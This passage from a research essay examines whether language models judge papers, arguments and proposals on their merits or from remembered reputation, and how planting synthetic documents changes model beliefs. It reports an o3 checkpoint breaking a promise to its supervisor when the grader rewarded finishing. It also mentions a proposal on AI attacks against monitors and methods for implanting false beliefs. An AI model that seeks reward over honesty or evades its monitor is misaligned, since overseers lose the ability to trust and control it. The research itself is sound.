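The drop is 2 for the famous argument and 5 for the other, so the model responds to the flaw only 40% as strongly when the argument is famous. A fixed bonus for fame cancels out because it raises both famous versions equally. Extra difficulty also cancels out if the change makes both arguments harder to follow by the same amount.

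A model may also assume the altered premise is a mistake and judge Singer's original argument without saying so. The researcher can check comprehension here as well by asking the model to restate premise 2 after its verdict. As another control, the researcher can reword the famous version without changing its meaning, which should not affect the score.

The unfamiliar conclusion should also be about as believable as the famous one. When Wu and colleagues had models decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, the models were right more often when the correct answer matched their judgment of whether the conclusion was true. The models seem to have judged partly by the conclusion alone.

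### A war crimes appeal with two precedents

Legal experiments can change the substance of a case in a similar way. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The appeal is based on a real case in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a general of aiding war crimes. The question is whether the law requires his help to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes.

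Half of the versions included a real precedent that favors upholding the conviction, and the other half included an older one that favors overturning it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. This makes no legal difference, so it serves as a control.

GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favored upholding it, and in about three quarters of runs when the precedent favored reversal. The defendant's character had no significant effect. The human judges were not significantly influenced by the precedent but were more sympathetic to the remorseful defendant. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the decisions followed the precedent in 13 of those repeats.

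Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 17 or 18 for all four combinations. Its own decisions depended on the precedent, but its predictions of the judges' decisions hardly did. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's verdict can be more than a guess at what people would say. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o learned from its training text the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules. If so, it was applying a standard it had learned from people to the case at hand.

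GPT-4o still upheld many convictions when the precedent pointed the other way. It can't have been repeating the outcome of the real appeal, which overturned the conviction. Posner and Saran suspect that it upheld them because it has learned that most appeals fail. When they had it assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it followed the precedent more closely. It might also have been drawing on its memory of later law, since the tribunal rejected the "specific direction" requirement in 2014, which is a reason to doubt a precedent from 2004. Upholding the conviction isn't clearly a mistake either, since the experiment treats the precedent as persuasive, not binding.

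### Planting errors in papers

Research papers have no agreed correct score, but a paper with a serious error is worse than the same paper without it. Several studies therefore insert errors into papers and check whether the models' reviews mention them.

Alharbi, whose two older open-weight models gave nearly every paper a 7, planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts. The models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to check the claims against the results. With the ordinary prompt, they found none of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

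Newer models find many more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong numbers, faulty equations and misreported citations. Each model reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report, and once with detailed instructions on what to check.

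| Share of errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Almost all systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, as expected if their reviews depend on the content. A reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted error, so the systems also reviewed copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to these copies were clearly false, although objections to the mathematics were much less reliable.

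Gemini's results show how much the prompt can affect whether a model misses an error. The papers' reputations can't explain the misses, because all 30 papers appeared after the models' training cutoffs. The models either didn't detect these errors or didn't report them.

Remembering other papers can even make a model's verdict on a new one more accurate. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% of those in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models' greater familiarity with the machine learning literature, which lets them recognize when a paper credits a method to the wrong source.

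Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important sentences. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure they took, and no system pointed out that it was missing. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that made more comments generally caught more errors.

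People miss planted errors as well. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended the papers for acceptance.

### When the score stays the same

A review can mention an error and still give the paper the same score, so detection rates don't show whether the verdict depends on the substance.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared how whole reviews changed after damaging and harmless edits. They used GPT-4o-mini to edit 133 published papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim. The harmless edits included switching to British spelling. None of a dozen reviewing systems reacted significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones in score, tone or number of comments on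 soundness. The test could have detected a reaction, because it easily identified a simulated reviewer that always reported the flaw and lowered its score. The harmless edits alone changed the content of the reviews considerably, and without that comparison, these changes might have looked like a response to the flaws. The strongest models tested were GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, found something similar when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reviewed papers. They changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that the text contradicted results elsewhere in the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When Haiku or Sonnet reviews the same unchanged paper twice, the two scores differ by more than that.

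Nguyen and Bagci take this to mean that the models see the errors but give them little weight. The first claim is less certain than the second, because they also counted a wrong number quoted in a review's summary as a sign that the model had seen the error, when it may only have been repeating a result it believed. A small penalty may also be reasonable. If a paper reports an accuracy of 84.8% in the text and 81.8% in the table, a human reviewer might assume a typing error and ask the authors to fix it.

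The scores are much harder to defend in another version, where Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table. Opus 5.5 lowered its score by about 6 points and Sonnet 5.5 by about 2.5, while Haiku 5.5 didn't lower it at all. An empirical paper without its evidence should lose far more than that, unless the models scored it as if the missing parts existed somewhere else.

These papers were also too new to have a reputation in the training text. Both a and b·R in the formula seem small for them, so the score comes mostly from c, the model's general leniency. A score that stays the same when the substance changes is therefore not enough to show that a model is repeating other people's opinions.

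Scoring papers one at a time may also miss differences that a model can detect. In a pilot, Nguyen and Bagci showed a model the clean and altered versions of each paper side by side, and it chose the clean one in most pairs.

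## How well do models judge what nobody has discussed?

Altering a famous work leaves its reputation in place. A fresh item is too new to have one, so the formula for a verdict shrinks to

v = c + a·m + noise

where c is the model's general leniency and a the weight it gives to merit. If a model ranks fresh items correctly, it must have found the differences in the items themselves. No other test rules out recalled verdicts so cleanly.

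A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a model picks the better of two papers 85% of the time when people have discussed them, and 65% of the time when nobody has. It may have relied on the discussion, or the undiscussed pairs may be harder. To find out, a researcher can give both sets to an older model trained before any of the papers appeared. If the older model scores 65% on the discussed papers and 60% on the others, the discussed ones are about 5 points easier. Assuming this difference in difficulty affects both models equally, the remaining 15 points of the newer model's gap probably come from the discussion. Papers that attract discussion also tend to be more striking, so the researcher should match the two sets first, for instance by asking experts who don't know what people said about the papers to rate them all.

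### Research proposals written for the test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some more. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. One of the new proposals was to measure whether an AI system attacks its monitor more successfully when it can observe details such as the monitor's response times.

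Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence, and no more often than chance otherwise.

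For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 comparisons among 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. That estimate often combines scores from two people, because few researchers had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with that person's taste.

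Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The scores average 52% and vary about as much as they would if every model had tossed a coin for each pair. If 19 models tossed coins independently, the best would score close to 60% on average, so Fable 5's overall score is weak evidence of skill.

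The effect of reasoning effort is somewhat better evidence. Fable 5 scored 48% at the lowest effort setting and 60% at the highest. When it rated proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both versions of the test, though both use the same 92 pairs. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 51%. It came out in July 2026, so the results don't cover later models such as Opus 5.5.

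### Why the scores were so low

The question in the prompt apparently misled the models here, though reputation can't have. The instructions told both researchers and models to ignore how well a proposal answered the question. With the questions shown, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions, but only 31% of the time on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the written justifications, and 42% of those for same-question pairs rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, which is only about three of the 18 pairs.

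Some models were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability for a proposal by 24 points on average, and Fable 5's by 4. But asking Gemini again in the same order changed its answer by 19 points, so most of the change wasn't due to the order. The reported accuracies average over both orders.

The models also had different priorities from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was newer. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but hardly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with their own. The models could apparently recognize a quality that the researchers valued, but gave it little weight.

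The way the proposals were produced may have made the test even harder. Opus 4.6 drafted about 80 proposals per question, and its own ratings helped decide which ones were kept. This filtering had probably removed most of the flaws that a model can easily see by the time the researchers read any proposals.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE*'s comparison of models with people. The researchers had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't, and without discussion the researchers agreed no better than chance either. One of the study's authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, but argued that a good reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time for something better than imitating such a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and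 doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Models do much better at reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can practically settle, many of them from philosophy. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests of this reasoning into a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the highest possible score. Opus 5 leads with 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal model would score only about 91 because human ratings are noisy.

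LMCA makes up 60% of the index. It contains 560 texts that defend a position and 1,461 expert-rated critiques of them. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The idea is that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can still often agree about whether an objection to it is good.

An example from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, shows what this requires. One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

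1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts scored it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because premise 1 is only about what Dahlia believes. Another critique is that premise 2 already contains an "ought". The experts scored that one between 0.95 and 1, because anyone who accepts that all her beliefs are true has accepted her moral beliefs too. Claude Opus 4 scored the critique of premise 1 at 0.9 and called the supposed mistake "a well-known fallacy". It seems to have recognized a familiar objection to arguments of this kind without checking whether the objection applied to premise 1.

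In the 2025 version of LMCA, 276 of the 442 position texts came from books, magazines, blogs or online forums, so a model's training data may include both the text and the usual replies to it. The critiques are newer, since models wrote about half of them, and the dataset is available only on request. A model therefore probably can't recall the rating of a particular critique, but it may recognize a standard objection. Comparing a model's accuracy on published and newly written positions would show how much familiarity helps, if the critiques are equally hard to rate.

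A model can also score well without judging the quality of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A model that only recognized who had written each critique would therefore agree with the experts to some extent.

DTBench, which counts for 20% of the index, is closer to a fresh test. Its 407 multiple-choice questions concern situations in which someone can predict a model's choices or a model deals with copies of itself. In an invented example, two copies of a program in identical rooms must each press a red or a blue button, and they win only if they press different buttons. If the program doesn't choose at random, both copies press the same button and lose. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper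 checked them all.

Fable 5 answers 98% of these questions correctly. Oesterheld and others published a dataset on similar problems in 2024, so the subject wasn't new to the model, but recalled answers can hardly explain such accuracy on hundreds of mostly original questions. The model must be applying learned principles to new cases. However, these questions leave little room for opinion. Cooper and colleagues expect fully correct answers to score 100 or very nearly, but put the practical ceiling for LMCA at about 85.

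This difference may help explain the low scores on research proposals. A reader can usually judge a critique from the text alone, but the value of a research plan also depends on how its experiments would turn out. When the researchers Baig and colleagues recruited disagreed, the most common cause was different expectations about questions like how well a technique would generalize.

### Checking opinions without an answer key

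The remaining 20% of the index comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions contradict each other, since nobody can mark an opinion on a disputed question right or wrong.

Let A be the claim that insects feel pain, and B the claim that most countries will have laws against hurting insects by 2100. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, so

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose one copy of a model puts P(A) at 0.30 and another copy, asked separately, puts P(A and B) at 0.40. Whatever the right probabilities p and q are, q can't exceed p, and therefore

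|0.30 − p| + |0.40 − q| ≥ 0.10

We can tell without an expert that at least one of the two answers is wrong by 0.05 or more. ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 model-generated constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked by hand.

A model that repeats what people say about each question separately should often fail such tests, because mostly different people write about insect pain and about future laws, and nobody makes their estimates consistent. But a model can also fail because its answers vary between runs. If it puts P(A) at 0.45 and P(A and B) at 0.43, and each answer shifts by 0.05 from one run to the next, it will sometimes rate "A and B" as more likely than A by chance. Averaging many runs would distinguish this noise from a stable contradiction.

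Passing the test reveals less about where an opinion came from. A model would pass if it reproduced the views of one coherent school of philosophy, or if it answered 0.5 to every simple claim and 0.25 to every combination of two. Cooper and colleagues mainly treat failure as a reason to distrust a model's reasoning on the questions where its answers conflict.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

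Expert ratings can also serve as training data. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a team trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B on the LMCA ratings. The model rates a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. Its score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Training raises the probabilities of digits close to the expert's rating.

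The team measured how often the model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes where the experts' ratings of the two were further apart. On critiques held out from training, the trained model did better than the original in all five splits of the data. It closed about half of the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the gain came from very weak critiques. In one split, among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. The trained model gave none of them a score that high. It might have learned to recognize bad arguments, or only to give lower scores to the fluent style of model-written text.

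The trained model kept its advantage when the team had the critiques reworded, so the advantage can't have depended on the exact wording. With Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the original model in two of the five splits. Longer training may help. The team tried it in one of the other splits, where it cut the trained model's error on the translations from 0.084 to 0.055.

The team acknowledges that a superficial cue, such as a confident tone, might survive rewriting. A stronger test would keep the style and change the substance, as the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument nearly do. They make the same complaint, but one is worthless and the other excellent, mainly because of the choice of premise. Even a judge that passed this test would have learned from a few people's ratings and might share their blind spots.

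### New plans made from old papers

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests judgments of research plans, but its plans come from papers, some of which have been public for several years. The researchers took submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. They kept 1,099 plans whose soundness the conference's reviewers had largely agreed on, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

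Twelve models approved an average of 74% of the unsound plans and 92% of the sound ones. When a stricter prompt instructed them to assume a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound plans and 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the ordinary prompt, rejected every plan with the strict one. The strict prompt mainly changed the models' leniency (c in the formula) and did little to help them tell sound plans from unsound ones.

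The reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have marked some plans down for disappointing results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models approved 65% of the plans that these researchers found unsound, and the same share of those that the reviewers had found unsound among the 327. But only one researcher judged each plan, so it isn't clear how well a second would have done.

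Since ICLR publishes its reviews, a model that remembered and relied on them should have rejected most of the unsound plans. The high approval rate therefore suggests that the models weren't repeating the reviews. Ho and colleagues also tested models on 2026 submissions, which were too recent to be in their training data. The approval rate for unsound plans was 77% on these submissions, compared with 74% for the whole set. This resembles the comparison of discussed and fresh items, but the submissions weren't matched for difficulty, so the result could hide a small effect of memory.

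The models' judgments do depend on what the plans say. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments clearly didn't fit the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much worse at detecting subtler flaws.

### Fresh work on familiar topics

Even when nobody has discussed a paper, people may have written thousands of papers like it. A judge might find such a paper more convincing because its topic and methods are familiar.

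Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, looked for signs of this in a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write economics papers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares these papers in pairs with one another and with papers from leading journals, and the results give each paper an Elo rating, as in chess. Zampa measured how crowded each paper's area is by comparing its abstract with 1.7 million economics abstracts. AI-written papers rated 45 points higher for each standard deviation of crowding, enough to raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. For human-written papers, the difference was 11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

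If the judge favored familiar topics, human-written papers in crowded areas should benefit too, but they showed no clear gain. Zampa therefore thinks it more likely that the AI agents write better papers where there is more literature to learn from. But with only 41 human-written papers, the 95% range for their gain runs from −34 to 56 points, which includes the 45-point gain found for AI-written papers. Some of the human-written papers may also have been in the judge's training data, and their reputations could have hidden any effect of the topic. Zampa suggests having people judge the papers as well. If they also preferred the AI-written papers in crowded areas to those in less crowded ones, the papers in crowded areas would probably be better.

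### When the answer key is an opinion

Apart from the consistency test and DTBench, these benchmarks all reward agreement with experts. A model can reach that agreement by judging well or by predicting what experts will say. In their main prompt, Baig and colleagues told the model to set its own taste aside and predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. In a second prompt, they asked for the model's own judgment.

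| Model | Predicting the researcher | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% |

The margins of error are about 10 points, so the differences between the columns could be chance. A model can also be equally accurate both times without giving the same answers. The pairs on which its two answers differ would show whether its own judgment or its prediction is closer to the researchers' view.

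Baig and colleagues also tried adding examples of the researchers' earlier ratings to the prompt. Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. Some of the models' written justifications then relied on a reviewer's habits. One described the reviewer as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and noted how that person had scored a similar proposal. This is a sensible way to predict someone's rating, but it doesn't assess the proposal.

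Some studies of peer review judge success by later outcomes, which avoids relying on expert opinion, but good measures of outcome are hard to find for research ideas. *TastyBench* uses the speed at which a paper gathers citations. Models predict citation speed badly, and the benchmark's creators suspect that it is a flawed measure of a project's worth.

The experts' own changes of mind could help. Both LMCA and the dataset of safety proposals keep the scores that raters gave before discussion as well as the revised ones. Where someone corrected a misreading, a model that predicts first reactions should match the old score, and a careful reader should match the new one. (A model that predicts experts' considered opinions would match the new one too.)

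Cooper and colleagues report that, on 52 critiques, GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.206 from Emery Cooper's first ratings and by 0.169 from the average of all raters' final ratings, where 0 is perfect agreement. Careful reading would produce this pattern, but almost any competent judge would come closer to the average, because it is less noisy than one person's first attempt. Cooper had also rechecked most of these ratings while looking at the verdicts of the best LLM judges, which may have moved the ratings slightly towards the models' own.

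## Does changing the training text change the verdict?

A new item, such as an unpublished short story, has no reputation, so a researcher can give it one. The researcher could generate several thousand reviews and forum threads that praise the story, and a matching set that call it dull. They could then train one copy of a model on the praise and another on the complaints, and have both copies read and score the story.

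The formula for label swaps divided reputation into what a label brings and what the model remembers about the text itself (R, with the weight b₁). Here both copies get the same prompt, and only R differs:

v(praised) − v(panned) = b₁·(R(praised) − R(panned))

Both copies read the same story, so its merit cancels when their verdicts are compared. The remaining difference is the effect of the reviews, which a label swap can't detect. This is also the most direct causal test, because the researcher decides which copy is trained on which reviews, whereas famous and obscure works differ in many ways besides their fame.

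No published study seems to have run this experiment with opinions about a specific work. The closest is probably *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), which trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on official conference reviews, then trained copies of it on further reviews, varying the share written by machines. All the copies reviewed the same 2,000 papers. Those trained on machine-written reviews gave more of their ratings within a narrow range, so changing the training text did change verdicts on the same papers. But the training data excluded those papers and their reviews, so the copies had learned to use the rating scale differently and had learned nothing about the papers' reputations.

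Researchers have also changed training text to study other questions, and their methods could be adapted to verdicts.

### Training on invented documents

The method that takes the least compute is to train a finished model a little further. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) start with a description of a world in which some false claim is true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model breaks the description into key facts, lists kinds of documents that might mention them, and writes and revises tens of thousands of such documents. The researchers then train the model under study, usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 40,000 of these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

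Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts. They test this in four ways. The model answers multiple-choice questions about the claim, chooses between the true and the false version, and answers open questions about it. In the strictest test, it reads full accounts of both versions and reasons about which is more likely to be true. The more a claim contradicted what the model already knew, the less likely the model was to judge it true in this last test. One copy of Haiku, trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, used that law to solve a physics problem but recognized it as false when it saw both accounts.

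A model that reads a story before judging it has the evidence in its prompt, much like the model that sees both accounts. A planted opinion might therefore affect the verdict when the prompt gives only the story's title, but not when it includes the text. The short-story experiment should include both kinds of prompt.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, and looked at three things:

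- **Use in related tasks.** A model that believes in hotter ovens should, for example, estimate a higher maintenance budget for a bakery.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false, asked it to criticize a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They checked whether the model's internal activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

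When a persuasive prompt asserted the claim, the model used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Editing single facts directly in the model's weights worked poorly throughout. Training on documents produced beliefs that mostly survived the challenges, except for some of the most obvious falsehoods. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of extra reasoning made almost no difference. The internal evidence was weaker, since a classifier could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried a compromise, training models to accept whatever facts appear in a special section of the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs still didn't survive several turns of push-back.

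These results suggest starting with obscure or new works, because nothing in the training text contradicts the claim that an unpublished story is dull, while decades of criticism contradict the claim that *Beloved* is clumsy. Slocum and colleagues also caution that they tested only factual claims and that normative beliefs might behave differently. "This story is dull" is normative, but "critics found this story dull" is a factual claim about people, so the method can probably teach it. The experiment would then measure whether the model's own verdict changes.

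Some evidence suggests that opinions trained into a model spread to other topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. Their answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the shift still appeared on a test of gender bias. However, the conversations may just have taught the models to talk like partisans, which is different from training them on text that says other people hold an opinion.

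Training can also change more than the researcher intended. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model changed its answers on control statements, though those answers should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model's answers on the controls changed less, but it didn't always apply the new belief to related questions. If praise for one story makes a model more generous to all stories, the general leniency c has changed, and the simple subtraction above would include that change in the effect of reputation.

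Using many stories solves this. Copy A trains on praise for half of them and complaints about the rest, and copy B the other way round. Let d be the difference in leniency between the copies and g the effect of praise compared with complaints. Then, on average,

v(A) − v(B) = d + g for the first half

v(A) − v(B) = d − g for the second half

Half the difference between these two lines is g. With only one story, g could also be an accident of that particular training run.

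### Setting the critics against the text

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used invented documents to test whether a model tries to do what its users and developers want or whatever earns a high score in training. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model learns to get higher scores. It could learn either aim, and both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

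The first attempts failed. The researchers trained models to please a particular party, such as the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and then gave them documents stating that some party preferred a certain coding style. The models adopted the style to about the same extent whichever party the documents named. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required the style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer.

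Their solution was to give two parties opposite preferences. In one set of documents the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. One copy of the model trains on each set. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses style f and R₂ how often the second copy does, then

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A rate has little room to move near 0% or 100%, and the logit makes changes there comparable with changes in the middle. For models trained to please a known party, the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

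They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish the job. The documents described the grader as favoring either honesty or finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership as favoring the other. A late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an early version. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one. Although the evidence comes from a single training run, it shows that documents about what others prefer can greatly change a model's behavior.

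The same design could test whether a model's verdict on a paper follows the critics or the paper itself. A researcher takes an obscure mathematics paper and prepares a second version with a broken proof. The researcher trains one copy of the model on reports that critics admired the paper, and another on reports that they dismissed it. Each copy then scores both versions. The table gives invented scores for three kinds of judge.

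| | Admired, sound proof | Admired, broken proof | Dismissed, sound proof | Dismissed, broken proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies only on the proof | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Relies only on the critics | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Relies on both | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The critics' admiration raises the last judge's score by 2 points on average, and a sound proof raises it by 3. The altered items described earlier measure only the effect of the proof, and the planted reviews alone measure only the effect of the critics. Testing both together also shows whether admiration makes a judge less sensitive to a flaw in the proof.

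Højmark and colleagues took several precautions that would matter here too. Their documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, because a model could simply imitate such an example. Likewise, the planted reviews should come from human critics, not AI judges. The two sets of reviews should be equally long and varied. The researcher should also ask each copy what the critics thought of the paper, because an unchanged verdict may only mean that the copy didn't recall the reviews. In some of the o3 tasks, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them.

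Belief transfer can't be removed entirely, because a model that learns that experts admired a proof has some reason to think the proof is sound. Reviews also give reasons, which creates a related difficulty. If the planted reviews include a claim that the third lemma fails, the model may check the lemma and find the error itself. Its verdict would then depend on the reviews only because they led it to check the lemma. Using one set of reviews with only verdicts and another with reasons would separate this effect from belief transfer.

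### Adding or removing discussion before training

Another method, which takes more compute, changes the training text from the start of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on people's writing about dangerous AI makes models behave worse. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, 9.3% of the data in the main stage of training, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful option. The invented documents covered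 situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Share of harmful choices | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

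A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference. Adding descriptions of bad behavior changed little and had no effect on the other scenarios. Adding descriptions of good behavior had a very large effect, which carried over almost completely to the other scenarios. After identical chat training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model with the good examples still made harmful choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model with the bad examples did worse than the ordinary one before chat training but better after it. A study of verdicts should therefore test the finished chat model as well as the pretrained one.

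These results show that discussion in the training text can affect a model's choices, but they aren't direct evidence about secondhand verdicts. The invented documents describe AI systems facing similar choices, so the model may have learned how an AI assistant is supposed to act. For the short story, the equivalent would be thousands of documents in which AI judges praise it. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-center chip.

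Adding documents late in training takes much less compute. When the good examples appeared only in the last 1% of training, the finished chat model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. But removing discussion from the training text requires training a new model, because the old one has already learned from it.

That cost would be easier to justify if one pair of models could test thousands of works at once. A researcher could divide the works at random into two halves, then remove reviews of one half from the first model's training text and reviews of the other half from the second's. Every work would then have a reputation in one model and little or none in the other. If the filter left the works themselves in place, both models would have seen each work but only one would have seen its reviews. Recall probes can't distinguish these two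 kinds of exposure. A filter can find a review that names the book, but it will miss a passing remark about "that overrated whale novel", so it would be hard to remove every opinion.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

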